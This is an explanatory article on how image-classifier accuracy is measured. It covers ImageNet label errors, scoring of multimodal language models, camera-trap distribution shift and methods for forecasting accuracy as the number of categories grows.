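# Robustness of image classifiers as categories expand and distribution shifts

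## What an image classifier's accuracy figure measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a list of categories, called its label set. The number of categories in the label set is written k. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images for which it picks the category that people have recorded as correct. Accuracy usually falls when the label set grows or when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Researchers call a classifier robust if its accuracy holds up under such changes.

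Classifying camera-trap pictures involves most of the difficulties at once. A camera trap is a motion-triggered camera that an ecologist straps to a tree and leaves for months. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that large projects collect so many pictures that sorting them by hand could take decades. SpeciesNet, the classifier Google built to sort them, has nearly 2,500 animal categories.

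### One score per category

Take a camera-trap photograph of a roe deer. It enters the classifier as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network called the encoder converts this grid, x, into a shorter list of numbers, f(x), which describes the image's visual features. For each category c the classifier also has a list of weights, w_c, of the same length as f(x). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the category's score:

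score of c = w_c · f(x)

Many classifiers add a category-specific constant to each score. The classifier computes all k scores and answers with the category that has the highest. If roe deer gets 7.1, fallow deer 6.9 and badger 0.4, the answer is "roe deer", and this 0.2 lead counts the same toward accuracy as a much larger one. Software often converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, but this keeps their order, so the answer stays the same.

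A classifier that chooses the category with the highest score always produces an answer. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports a consequence of this in DeepFaune-UK, a system that uses a detector to find animals in a picture and then a classifier to assign each one to one of 28 British categories. The test included 2,857 photographs labelled as empty. In many of them, the detector selected a patch of background, and the classifier had no "empty" category to choose. The system named an animal in 848 of the 2,857 photographs, most often a cat.

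Models differ in where the weights come from. A supervised classifier learns them, together with the encoder, from labelled images of the k categories. Training fixes its label set, so adding a category requires labelled images of that category and training again.

An image-text model, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, learns from images paired with text. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training gives matching pairs higher scores. The weights for "badger" are the text encoder's output for that word, so a tester can type in any set of labels. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did this with BioCLIP 2, an image-text model for biology, by entering each species' common name and choosing the species with the highest score.

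A multimodal language model takes an image and a written request and replies in free text. It usually doesn't give the tester a list of k scores, so the tester has to convert the reply into a category. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tried listing all the categories in the request and asking the model to choose one. They also let the model name the object freely and used a text encoder to find the nearest category name. The model's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how accurate the conversion is.

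### ImageNet and its two measures

Most published accuracy figures for general-purpose classifiers come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first described in 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that by August 2014 ImageNet had about 14.2 million pictures covering 21,841 of these groups. The pictures came from image search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed its category.

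An "ImageNet score" nearly always means accuracy on the 1,000 categories of a yearly competition that began in 2010, not on the full ImageNet collection. The organisers chose the categories so that none contains another in the hierarchy. The list has stayed the same since 2012, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept back. Researchers report results on the validation images because those labels are public.

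Two features of ImageNet limit how well a score predicts performance in other uses. About 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which the organisers included to test fine distinctions, so telling terriers apart counts for far more in the score than it would in most applications. The organisers also gathered the validation images by the same method as the training images, so the score describes performance on pictures much like the ones the model learned from. Even a careful repeat of the collection, called ImageNetV2, produced lower scores.

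Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring category matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring categories. The ImageNet competition used top-5 because each image has only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the classifier has no way to determine which one the labeller had in mind. Top-5 accuracy can never be lower than top-1, and the difference can be large. The best model in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), for example, gets 89.3% top-1 and 97.4% top-5 on ImageNet. Two accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

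An accuracy figure also depends on which answers count as correct. DeepFaune, the European classifier that Fergus started from, has a single category for all squirrels and only coarse groups for birds. In Fergus's test on British photographs, DeepFaune version 1.5.0 scored 56.5% when only the exact species counted as correct, and 91.4% when the same answers had to be right only at DeepFaune's own level of detail.

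The winning top-5 error in the competition fell from 16.4% in 2012, the year a deep neural network called AlexNet first won, to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the contest. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was 56.5%, according to *MAPS* (2026), compared with the 89.3% above. Supervised classifiers still tend to lead on this test. On 625 of the categories with the original labels, Kisel and colleagues measured 90.1% for EVA-02, a supervised classifier, 84.1% for the image-text model SigLIP 2, and 76.4% for GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from 2024. Errors in the labels account for part of the gap.

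The textbook also repeats the well-known claim that the 2015 winner was "super-human" because its top-5 error was 3.57%, against about 5% for a trained human. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two annotators, and the 5% figure comes from only the first, who practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 6.8% wrong on the same images. The second annotator practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. The study therefore tested memory for a list of 1,000 names as well as eyesight, and it is weak evidence for any general claim about people and machines.

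### How far chance alone moves a score

If a classifier is right on a share p of all the images from some source, its measured accuracy on n images drawn at random will vary from draw to draw, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy. For a given n, the interval is widest when p is one half. With 10,000 images, the standard error is then 0.005, and the interval extends 0.98 percentage points to either side.

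| Test images | Interval at 50% accuracy | Interval at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 13.9 points | ± 8.3 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point | ± 0.6 points |
| 50,000 | ± 0.4 points | ± 0.3 points |

ImageNet has exactly 50 validation images per category, so a classifier's accuracy on a single category, such as whippets, is a rough estimate, even though its overall accuracy is quite precise.

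Russakovsky and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals for classifiers' error rates. They drew images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set was as large as the original, then scored the classifier on it. They did this many times to see how much the score varied. For GoogLeNet's error of 6.66% on 100,000 images, they got a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%, which matches the result of the standard formula for a proportion.

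Both methods assume that each image is an independent draw, which is false for camera-trap data. One passing deer sets off a burst of near-identical frames, and one camera photographs the same bushes all year. In Fergus's test of 20,212 photographs, DeepFaune beat the first DeepFaune-UK model by 2.6 points at DeepFaune's level of detail. If every photograph were independent, the 95% interval for that lead would run from about 2.1 to 3.0 points. Fergus resampled whole bursts instead and got 1.8 to 3.3. Resampling by the volunteer who had supplied the pictures, a rough proxy for the site, widened the interval to between −0.2 and 4.6, so the lead might not exist at new sites. The test had only 51 known contributors, and that number matters more than the number of photographs for a question about new sites.

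Overall accuracy also barely reflects errors on rare categories. The same test had 5,361 images of roe deer but only three each of muntjac and red squirrel. A model that gets all six of these images wrong loses only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy.

### Changes that the score does not cover

A 95% confidence interval for accuracy, however narrow, applies only to new images from the same source, classified using the same list of categories. An ecologist who takes a classifier to a new reserve may change both the image source and the list, and may also photograph animals that aren't on either list. These changes cause errors in different ways.

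**A longer label set.** The photographs stay the same and the list grows. At ten randomly chosen cameras, Jeon and colleagues first gave BioCLIP 2 only the species known to occur at each site, and its accuracy, averaged over species, was 82.5%. Then they gave it all 1,096 categories from their whole collection of cameras. Accuracy fell to 37.8%. The model and its score for the right species had not changed, but that score now had to beat more than a thousand others. (Jeon and colleagues call this the "open-set" setting, a term that other researchers keep for objects missing from the list. Here every animal was still on it.)

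An extra category makes a new error possible, but how often that error happens depends on how well the model separates the two animals. DeepFaune-UK labelled 407 roe deer photographs "fallow deer", a species that appeared nowhere in the test. Fergus attributes this to the extra categories, which give a model more ways to be wrong. However, DeepFaune also has a "fallow deer" category and applied that label to only six images, and a second DeepFaune-UK model with the same 28 categories and a newer encoder reduced the 407 errors to 126.

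In a **distribution shift**, the list of categories stays the same but the images change. Beery, Van Horn and Perona, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), were the first to study this with camera traps, and found that classifiers did poorly at locations absent from their training data. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (2020), repeated the test with Canadian images of 55 classes. Fergus reports that their best model's top-1 accuracy was 95.6% at the locations it had trained on and 68.7% at new ones. A fixed camera always has the same background, which a classifier can learn to associate with the species that usually walks past it.

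Images from a fixed camera can change over time as seasons change, plants grow, and the mix of animals shifts. Jeon and colleagues found that training on a site's own images lowered accuracy by more than ten points at six of their cameras. They traced the drop to differences between the training and test images, such as one set being mostly daytime pictures and the other mostly night pictures.

A **novel object** is one whose category is not in the label set. DeepFaune has no category for muntjac, a small deer introduced to Britain, so it cannot label one correctly, however clear the picture. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, warns that a system without an "unknown" option may put such an animal in the most similar category it has. Muntjac are not novel to DeepFaune-UK, which has the category, but it still missed all three muntjac images in the test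 and labelled 91 other photographs as muntjac. Three images from a single burst are too few to estimate its accuracy on muntjac, but they show that a classifier can fail to recognise an animal even when it has the right category.

Distribution shift and new categories often occur together. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the collapse in accuracy in a new region to both changed backgrounds and previously unseen species. These problems need different remedies. A known deer in a grey infrared picture looks nothing like the daylight training images, but *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) points out that a classifier should still name it, and should reject only species it has no category for. A system that rejects everything unfamiliar will reject the night-time deer along with the new species.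 To find out which problem a site has, a tester must therefore change the category list while keeping the photographs fixed, then change the photographs while keeping the list fixed, and then test separately on animals that are not on the list.

Deliberate deception is a fourth matter. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to cause an error. Suppose a park's cameras raise an alarm whenever the classifier labels an image "person". A poacher who knows this and has a copy of the classifier can try on patterned jackets at home until one changes the label. Accuracy is an average over the sampled images, so it can be high even if such a jacket exists. A larger random sample of ordinary photographs would estimate that average more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal whether the classifier can be fooled this way. To find out, testers have to search for inputs that fool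 it.

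## Checking the test labels and the answer format

A classifier loses credit whenever its answer differs from the recorded label, even when the label is wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. EVA-02, the most accurate supervised classifier in their test, disagrees with only about 9% of the original labels, so it must be repeating some of the mistakes. Testers therefore need to work out how much of a score is due to the model and how much is due to the test. With multimodal language models, how the tester asks the question and handles the reply can change the score by more than the labels do.

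### Faults in the labels

The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures judged one category name at a time. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, point out that a name can seem acceptable this way even when another category fits much better. One school bus was labeled "passenger car", although ImageNet has a "school bus" category. Other wrong labels are harder to spot. Volkov and colleagues found a sidewinder labeled "Saharan horned viper", and non-experts can hardly tell the two snakes apart. They confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

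When a picture shows several objects from the list of categories, its single label isn't always the obvious one. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, describe a picture labeled "picket fence" in which a groom and a gown are in the foreground and the fence is behind them.

Some ImageNet categories overlap. Every African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which is a separate category. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are also separate categories. In WordNet a sunglass is a lens for starting fires, but Kisel and colleagues report that the two categories contain the same kind of picture, so a classifier can only guess which of the two is the label.

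The remaining fault is that some pictures show nothing on the list of categories. Volkov and colleagues put 3.8% of the images in this group, which is part of their 12%. A badly chosen category name can cause this fault in almost all of a category's pictures. For example, nearly all the pictures under "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets, and the relabellers eventually renamed the category.

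Counts of these faults vary with the method. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6% of the validation labels were wrong, after software flagged suspicious labels and paid workers checked them. Shankar and colleagues found several valid labels on 18.2% of the images they checked, and Volkov and colleagues on 33.3%. Much of that difference comes from how thoroughly the annotators searched each image. Volkov's team began by labelling every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels across, and later labelled only objects that a person notices at once. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of ImageNet pictures, the experts initially agreed on only 77% of them.

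### Scoring with more than one correct label

The usual remedy is multi-label accuracy. For each image i, annotators record a set L_i of all the valid labels, and the scorer adds any interchangeable names, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer". If p_i is the classifier's single answer, then

multi-label accuracy = (images for which p_i is in L_i) ÷ (images scored)

The competition used top-5 accuracy to allow for images with several objects. Shankar and colleagues argue that this measure is too lenient on fine distinctions. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, for example, so a classifier can name all five and be marked correct without telling them apart. They reviewed every answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 images. The median model scored 8.9 points higher on multi-label accuracy than on top-1, and 7.4 points lower than on top-5. The ranking of the models changed little, so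 top-1 was still a decent way to compare them.

Beyer and colleagues had raters judge labels that a set of models had proposed, then compared classifiers' scores on the original ImageNet labels and the new ones. Among the less accurate half of the classifiers, each extra point on the original labels went with about 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, it went with only 0.51. Some of the later progress on ImageNet apparently came from predicting the original labels better rather than from recognizing images better.

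By 2022 the best classifiers were close to the limit of what even the improved labels could measure. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five review all 676 supposed mistakes of a model with 96.3% multi-label accuracy. About 44% were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct, the picture was ambiguous or the label was faulty. In one case the panel confirmed the answer "taxi" by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis in that city look like. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were ones most people would not make, such as calling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

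The panel checked only answers marked wrong under the existing labels, so it couldn't find cases where the model's answer matched a faulty label. Its corrections could therefore raise the model's score but could hardly lower it.

Better labels also allowed a fairer comparison between models and people. On 1,000 images, the best of Shankar's five trained labellers scored 97.3% and the best model scored 95.5%. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored that labeller with their updated labels and got 97.4%, compared with 98.6% for the best model of 2022. On inanimate objects alone, the labeller was still slightly ahead, at 99.0% to 98.8%.

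In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) automatically sorted the errors of 962 models. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors, but the share of severe, unexplained failures fell steadily as top-1 accuracy rose. A low top-1 score is therefore still a sign of a poor classifier, even if it understates the classifier's accuracy.

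### Which models gain from better labels

Studies up to 2023 mostly compared classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. Kisel and colleagues examined models trained without them. They relabelled the 31,250 validation images of 625 categories, leaving out most wildlife because non-experts label it badly, but keeping the dog breeds. They found several valid labels on 37.9% of the images and none on 4.3%. Another 9.6% had at least one valid label, but the original label was not valid.

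| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | multimodal language model | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | multimodal language model | 62.0% | 70.6% | +8.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | multimodal language model | 64.3% | 72.6% | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 |
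| SigLIP 2 (largest) | image-text model | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised classifier | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | supervised classifier | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

The new scores are slightly too high, because Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct for images with no valid label. Without those images, GPT-4o would score about 81.6% and EVA-02 about 89.6%. Either way, the gap shrinks from nearly 14 points to about 8. Faulty labels explain much of GPT-4o's apparent weakness, but EVA-02 is still clearly better.

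The supervised classifiers gain so little because they have already learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels from its training images. Beyer and colleagues showed this by comparing two real classifiers with an imaginary one that picks at random from a picture's valid labels. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the imaginary classifier would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. The real classifiers did so 71% of the time because they had learned which of the objects ImageNet's labels tend to name.

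Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, also found that classifiers tend to give ImageNet's label even when people consider a different object the main one. The label and people's choice differed in nearly a third of the pictures with several objects. A model that has never trained on ImageNet's labels cannot learn this tendency, so it loses points when only ImageNet's label counts as correct and regains them when any valid object counts.

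EVA-02's overall accuracy barely changed under the new labels because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Based on Kisel's figures, its answers went from right to wrong on about 5.8% of the images and from wrong to right on 5.7%. For GPT-4o, 3.6% went from right to wrong and 9.6% from wrong to right. On the 1,894 images where a single new label replaced a different old one, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 scored 26.8%. Both scores are low, so these images are hard to classify as well as badly labelled.

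Leaving out wildlife could have skewed the result, so the group also used an expert's labels for 159 pictures from four weasel-family categories. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%. The sample is small, but the pattern is the same, and here GPT-4o ends up more accurate than EVA-02.

### Newer models and newer labels

Volkov and colleagues, largely the same group, extended the relabelling to all 1,000 categories and tested models from 2026. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6% and Gemma 4's from 69.5% to 74.9%, while EVA-02's stayed at about 91%. This time they left out the images with no valid label, so the gains can't come from free credit on those images.

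GPT-4o scored 82.4% when choosing from a list of category names, whereas GPT-5.4 described the picture freely and software matched its reply to a category. GPT-5.4's test also included the wildlife categories. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered freely on the 625 categories, it scored 77.6% with the new labels.

A more serious worry is that the annotators saw models' suggestions while they worked. In an ongoing second round of checking, the suggestions come from multimodal language models, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may influence the annotators. That could favour the models that gain most, but it probably isn't the main cause of their gains, since Kisel's group had already found gains of similar size before the second round began. The suggestions also help catch real mistakes. In a trial on difficult pictures where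 GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators' new labels, the annotators accepted its answer on review, alone or alongside their own, about half the time.

The choice of relabelling can matter more than the choice of model. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 with three older sets of labels, and then with their own labels on the same images:

| Older labels from | Images | EVA-02, older labels | EVA-02, Volkov's labels |
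|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 84.7% | 91.0% |

The last column hardly varies, so the spread of almost 12 points in the column before it comes from the labels, not the pictures. Volkov and colleagues suggest that their stricter definitions may exclude some labels that earlier teams accepted. Multi-label accuracies of 96% and 91% are comparable only if both use the same labels.

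Test sets that reuse ImageNet's categories also contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many by examining the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time according to the new labels. On ImageNetV2, which repeated the original collection process, it contradicted the recorded label 11.2% of the time. They attribute the difference to wrong labels and estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabelled. The calculation assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both datasets. That is plausible for ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet, but much less plausible for test sets of sketches or deliberately hard photographs, where the method could count the models' errors as label errors.

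### How the question changes the answer

Researchers often test multimodal language models with multiple-choice questions that offer only a few category names. This is much easier than choosing from a closed list of every category name, or giving a free answer that the tester must then match to a category.

Kisel and colleagues tested four models on the same 625 pictures, one per category. In the first two columns, each picture came with four options, one of which was the original label. The "confusable" options were categories that EVA-02 tends to mix up with the right one.

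| Model | Three random alternatives | Three confusable alternatives | All 999 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

The models all look nearly perfect when the alternatives are chosen at random, so that format can't rank them. When they must choose from the full list of categories, the best model scores 32 points higher than the worst.

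The 99.6% is also suspicious because, according to the new annotations, 88 of the 625 original labels were not valid for their pictures. GPT-4o chose the original label on all but two or three pictures, so it must have chosen nearly all of the invalid ones too. If the options are a slightly wrong label and three unrelated ones, the model can choose the slightly wrong label by elimination, without being able to name the object.

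Picking alternatives with similar names is a partial fix. GPT-4o scored 95.9% when a language model picked the categories whose names were closest in meaning to the correct one. For "lens cap", the language model picked "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to tell apart from a lens cap in a photograph.

The closed list also causes a problem because models don't always stick to it. Over all 31,250 images, InternVL3.5 gave an answer outside the list 0.9% of the time, GPT-4o 5.3%, Qwen3-VL 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision 26.8%. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. Some are, but about a third of GPT-4o's were fragments of a name on the list, and about 6% were some version of "I don't know". Models also left the list most often when the image showed nothing on the list, and an outside answer in that case is hardly a recognition error.

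Kisel and colleagues recovered some of these answers with the method they used for free answers, which uses a text encoder to pick the category whose embedding is closest to the reply's. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%. GPT-4o's rose only from 75.4% to 76.4%, because it had given fewer such answers. The method assigns every reply to a category, so it also turns "I don't know" into a guess.

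The accuracy of free answers depends on how they are converted to categories. The same replies from Qwen3-VL scored 57.7% with one text encoder and 68.7% with another encoder and category names placed in short template sentences. Earlier researchers, who had looked for the category name inside the reply, concluded that free answers always do worse than choosing from a closed list. With the better conversion, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did better with free answers, while GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did better with the list. The comparison slightly favors the language models, because Kisel and colleagues chose the encoder and format that gave each one its best score on the test itself.

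Smaller choices about how the test is run can matter as much. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when it received ten images per request instead of one, while GPT-4o was unaffected. However, when all ten images came from the same category, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because it tended to give the whole batch one answer. A tester who sends the images folder by folder would inflate GPT-4o's score this way without noticing. Asking for a category's number instead of its name lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points and reduced LLaVA-OneVision's to 7.7%.

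These format comparisons cover GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 only with free answers. Newer models may well keep to a list more reliably, but testers should measure this for the model they are using.

### A checklist for reading a published score

- Before comparing two models, check that their scores use the same labels as well as the same measure.
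- Check what happened to images with no valid label. The scorer may have counted them as correct, counted them as wrong or left them out.
- For multiple choice, look for the number of options and how the tester chose them. Disregard a high score against random alternatives if the real task has a long list.
- For a closed list or free answers, look for the share of replies outside the list and the method of converting them. Be wary if the tester chose that method by its score on the test images.
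- Check that each request held one picture, or a random mixture.
- Ask what the error margin covers. Kisel and colleagues give ±0.2 points for GPT-4o's 74.7%, but that describes repeated runs on the same 625 pictures. For a new draw of pictures it would be about ±3.4.
- Look at a random hundred of the supposed mistakes. When Vasudevan and colleagues did this for one model on ImageNetV2, 47 of the hundred were correct answers or had problematic labels. Then look at a hundred of the supposed successes, since a bad label can also give credit for a wrong answer.

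## Estimating accuracy for a longer list of categories

An ecologist may have test pictures of 100 species but need a classifier for 1,000. Labelling pictures of the other 900 could take years, so it would help to forecast accuracy on the long list from results on the short one. When the list doubles or quadruples, forecasts from the published methods are often within a few percentage points of the actual accuracy. They can be far off when the list grows by more than that, or when the new categories resemble each other much more than the tested ones do.

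### How accuracy fell in the first large tests

Until 2010, almost nobody had tested a classifier on more than about 300 categories. That year, Deng, Berg and colleagues tested classifiers on 10,184 ImageNet categories in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* Each category had more than 200 images, for a total of about 9 million. They trained on half the images and tested on the other half. For comparison, they also drew shorter lists from the same collection, including three random sets of 200 categories.

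They compared four methods, all of which used hand-designed visual features instead of the trained encoder found in a modern classifier. Two gave each picture the category of the most similar training pictures. One judged similarity by the overall layout of the scene, and the other by counts of small local patterns. The third method used the same counts but trained a separate linear classifier to distinguish each category from all the others. The fourth also recorded roughly where in the picture each pattern occurred. Training the fourth method took about six years of processor time, which the group spread over a cluster of 66 machines.

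The best accuracy fell from 34% on 200 random categories to 6.4% on all 10,184. Deng and colleagues describe the decline as roughly a halving for each tenfold increase in the number of categories, although these two figures give a factor of about 2.7. Some of the extra loss may come from overlap, since the longest list included general categories as well as the specific ones within them. The accuracy of random guessing falls by a factor of ten for each tenfold increase, so the classifiers improved relative to guessing, from 68 times its accuracy to about 650 times.

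Accuracy declined gradually because most of the added categories were easy to tell apart from the correct one. A picture of a German shepherd becomes noticeably harder to classify when "husky" is added to the list, but not when "dishrag" is.

The ranking of methods in a small trial can also change when there are many more categories. On 200 categories, the separate linear classifiers clearly beat the two methods that looked for similar pictures, but on more than 7,000 the similarity methods were 11 to 16% more accurate in relative terms (only about half a percentage point, because all the accuracies were so low). Each linear classifier could still separate its own category from the others about as well as before. However, their training did not make the scores of different classifiers comparable, and among thousands of classifiers there was often one that gave a high score to a picture from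 another category.

Neural networks started with much higher accuracy. In *Learning Multiple Categories on Deep Convolution Networks*, Hajaj and Gillies (2018) trained a 34-layer network on random selections from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, nearly all of which had 1,300 training images.

| Categories | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 16% | 21.2% |

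(The paper also gives the last figure as 21.8%.) Here the error roughly doubles each time the list grows tenfold. That pattern can't continue indefinitely, because three more doublings would put the error at 170%. Hajaj and Gillies also trained a new network for every list, so their figures apply to a developer who retrains each time. A classifier that is given more categories without retraining may behave differently.

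### Why some short lists are harder than long ones

Deng and colleagues also built lists of related categories: 134 fungi, 183 hoofed animals and 262 vehicles. The order of difficulty was the same for all four methods. Accuracy on 200 random categories was more than three times as high as on the 134 fungi, even though the fungus list was shorter.

WordNet, the word hierarchy behind ImageNet, can be used to measure how closely related the categories in a list are. The distance between two categories is the height of the lowest group that contains both. A group's height is the longest path from it down to a category with nothing beneath it. A whipsnake and a ribbon snake are 3 apart, and a whipsnake and a sundial are 16 apart. The smaller the average distance over all pairs, the denser the list. Accuracy fell steadily as density rose, which is surprising because linguists built WordNet without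 considering how things look. The measure has flaws, such as placing tuna the fish far from tuna the food.

The 200 categories that ImageNet shares with Caltech-256, a popular test set at the time, were about as spread out and as easy to classify as a random selection. Good results on Caltech-256 were therefore weak evidence that a classifier could tell similar categories apart, such as types of mushroom.

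Hajaj and Gillies found the same effect with neural networks. They picked ten groups of ten similar categories, such as cars, birds and snakes, and trained a separate network on each group. The average error was 17.2%, compared with 4.8% for ten random categories. The error was only 2.4% for the ten birds but 24.9% for the ten snakes, which is about as high as for all 1,000 ImageNet categories together.

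They then trained one network on all 100 categories. Although the list was ten times as long, the average error rose only from 17.2% to 18.3%. The network put just 2.4% of the images in the wrong group, so most of its mistakes were within a group, such as confusing one kind of snake with another. Some of these mistakes were probably due to faulty labels, since ImageNet labels some convertible sports cars "convertible" and others "sports car".

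### The outscoring probability

Forecasting accuracy on a longer list requires a measure of how clearly the classifier gets each image right. For a given test image, the outscoring probability, C, is the chance that the right category scores higher than a wrong category drawn at random from the pool that the longer list will come from. If C is 0.999, one in a thousand wrong categories in the pool would outscore the right one on that image.

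On a list of k categories, the right one has k − 1 rivals and must beat them all. If the rivals are independent draws, the chance of that is C multiplied by itself k − 1 times. Averaging over images gives the formula:

expected accuracy at k categories = average over images of C^(k−1)

Kendrick Kay and colleagues used this idea in a 2008 study that identified which photograph a person was looking at by using a brain scan. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini proved it under two conditions in *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016). The categories must be a random sample from one pool, and the classifier's score for one category must not depend on which others are on the list. The group later called this kind of classifier a marginal classifier.

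Suppose half of the images have C = 0.99999, 30% have C = 0.999 and 20% have C = 0.9. The table gives the accuracy for each group and for all the images together.

| Images | C | 10 categories | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99999 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 30% | 0.999 | 99.1% | 90.6% | 36.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 38.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | | 87% | 77% | 61% | 45% |

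Overall accuracy falls slowly as categories are added because the classifier starts getting the hard images wrong early but keeps getting the easy ones right. The chance of a correct answer drops to one half with about 7 rival categories when C = 0.9, about 700 when C = 0.999, and about 69,000 when C = 0.99999. If every image instead had the average C of roughly 0.98, accuracy would be 83% at 10 categories, 13% at 100 and almost zero at 1,000. Real collections mix easy and hard images, so their accuracy falls more like the bottom row of the table.

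Accuracy halves with every tenfold increase in the number of categories only if, for any small value, half of the images whose chance of losing to a random rival is below that value also have a chance below a tenth of it. No general law guarantees this pattern. Zheng and colleagues proved that any distribution of C between 0 and 1 can occur for some classifier and some set of categories, so a tester has to estimate the distribution from data.

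The formula also explains how the more accurate of two methods on a short list can become the less accurate on a long one. On 20 characters of Telugu, an Indian script, Zheng and colleagues measured 94.7% for a simple method called naive Bayes and 92.2% for logistic regression. On 400 characters, naive Bayes scored 60.1% and logistic regression 71.1%. Accuracy on a short list mostly reflects how many images have a low C, while accuracy on a long list depends on how many have a C extremely close to 1, which a small trial barely measures.

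### Making a forecast

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017) turned the formula into a procedure in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*. The procedure starts from the classifier's scores for each of k₁ categories on every test image.

1. For each image, count the wrong categories that score below the right one.
2. For each smaller list size k, work out the share of possible lists on which the right category would win. This is the number of ways to choose k − 1 rivals from the beaten ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k − 1 rivals from all of them.
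3. Average these shares over the images. The result is a curve of accuracy against list size, up to k₁.
4. Fit a model of C to the results and use it to extend the curve.

Suppose a test has five categories and, for an image, the classifier scores the correct category higher than three of the other four. A three-category list that includes the correct category also includes two of the other four, and there are six possible pairs. In three of those pairs, both categories score lower than the correct one, so the classifier is right on half of the lists. With a marginal classifier, this calculation requires no retraining, because removing a category doesn't change the other scores.

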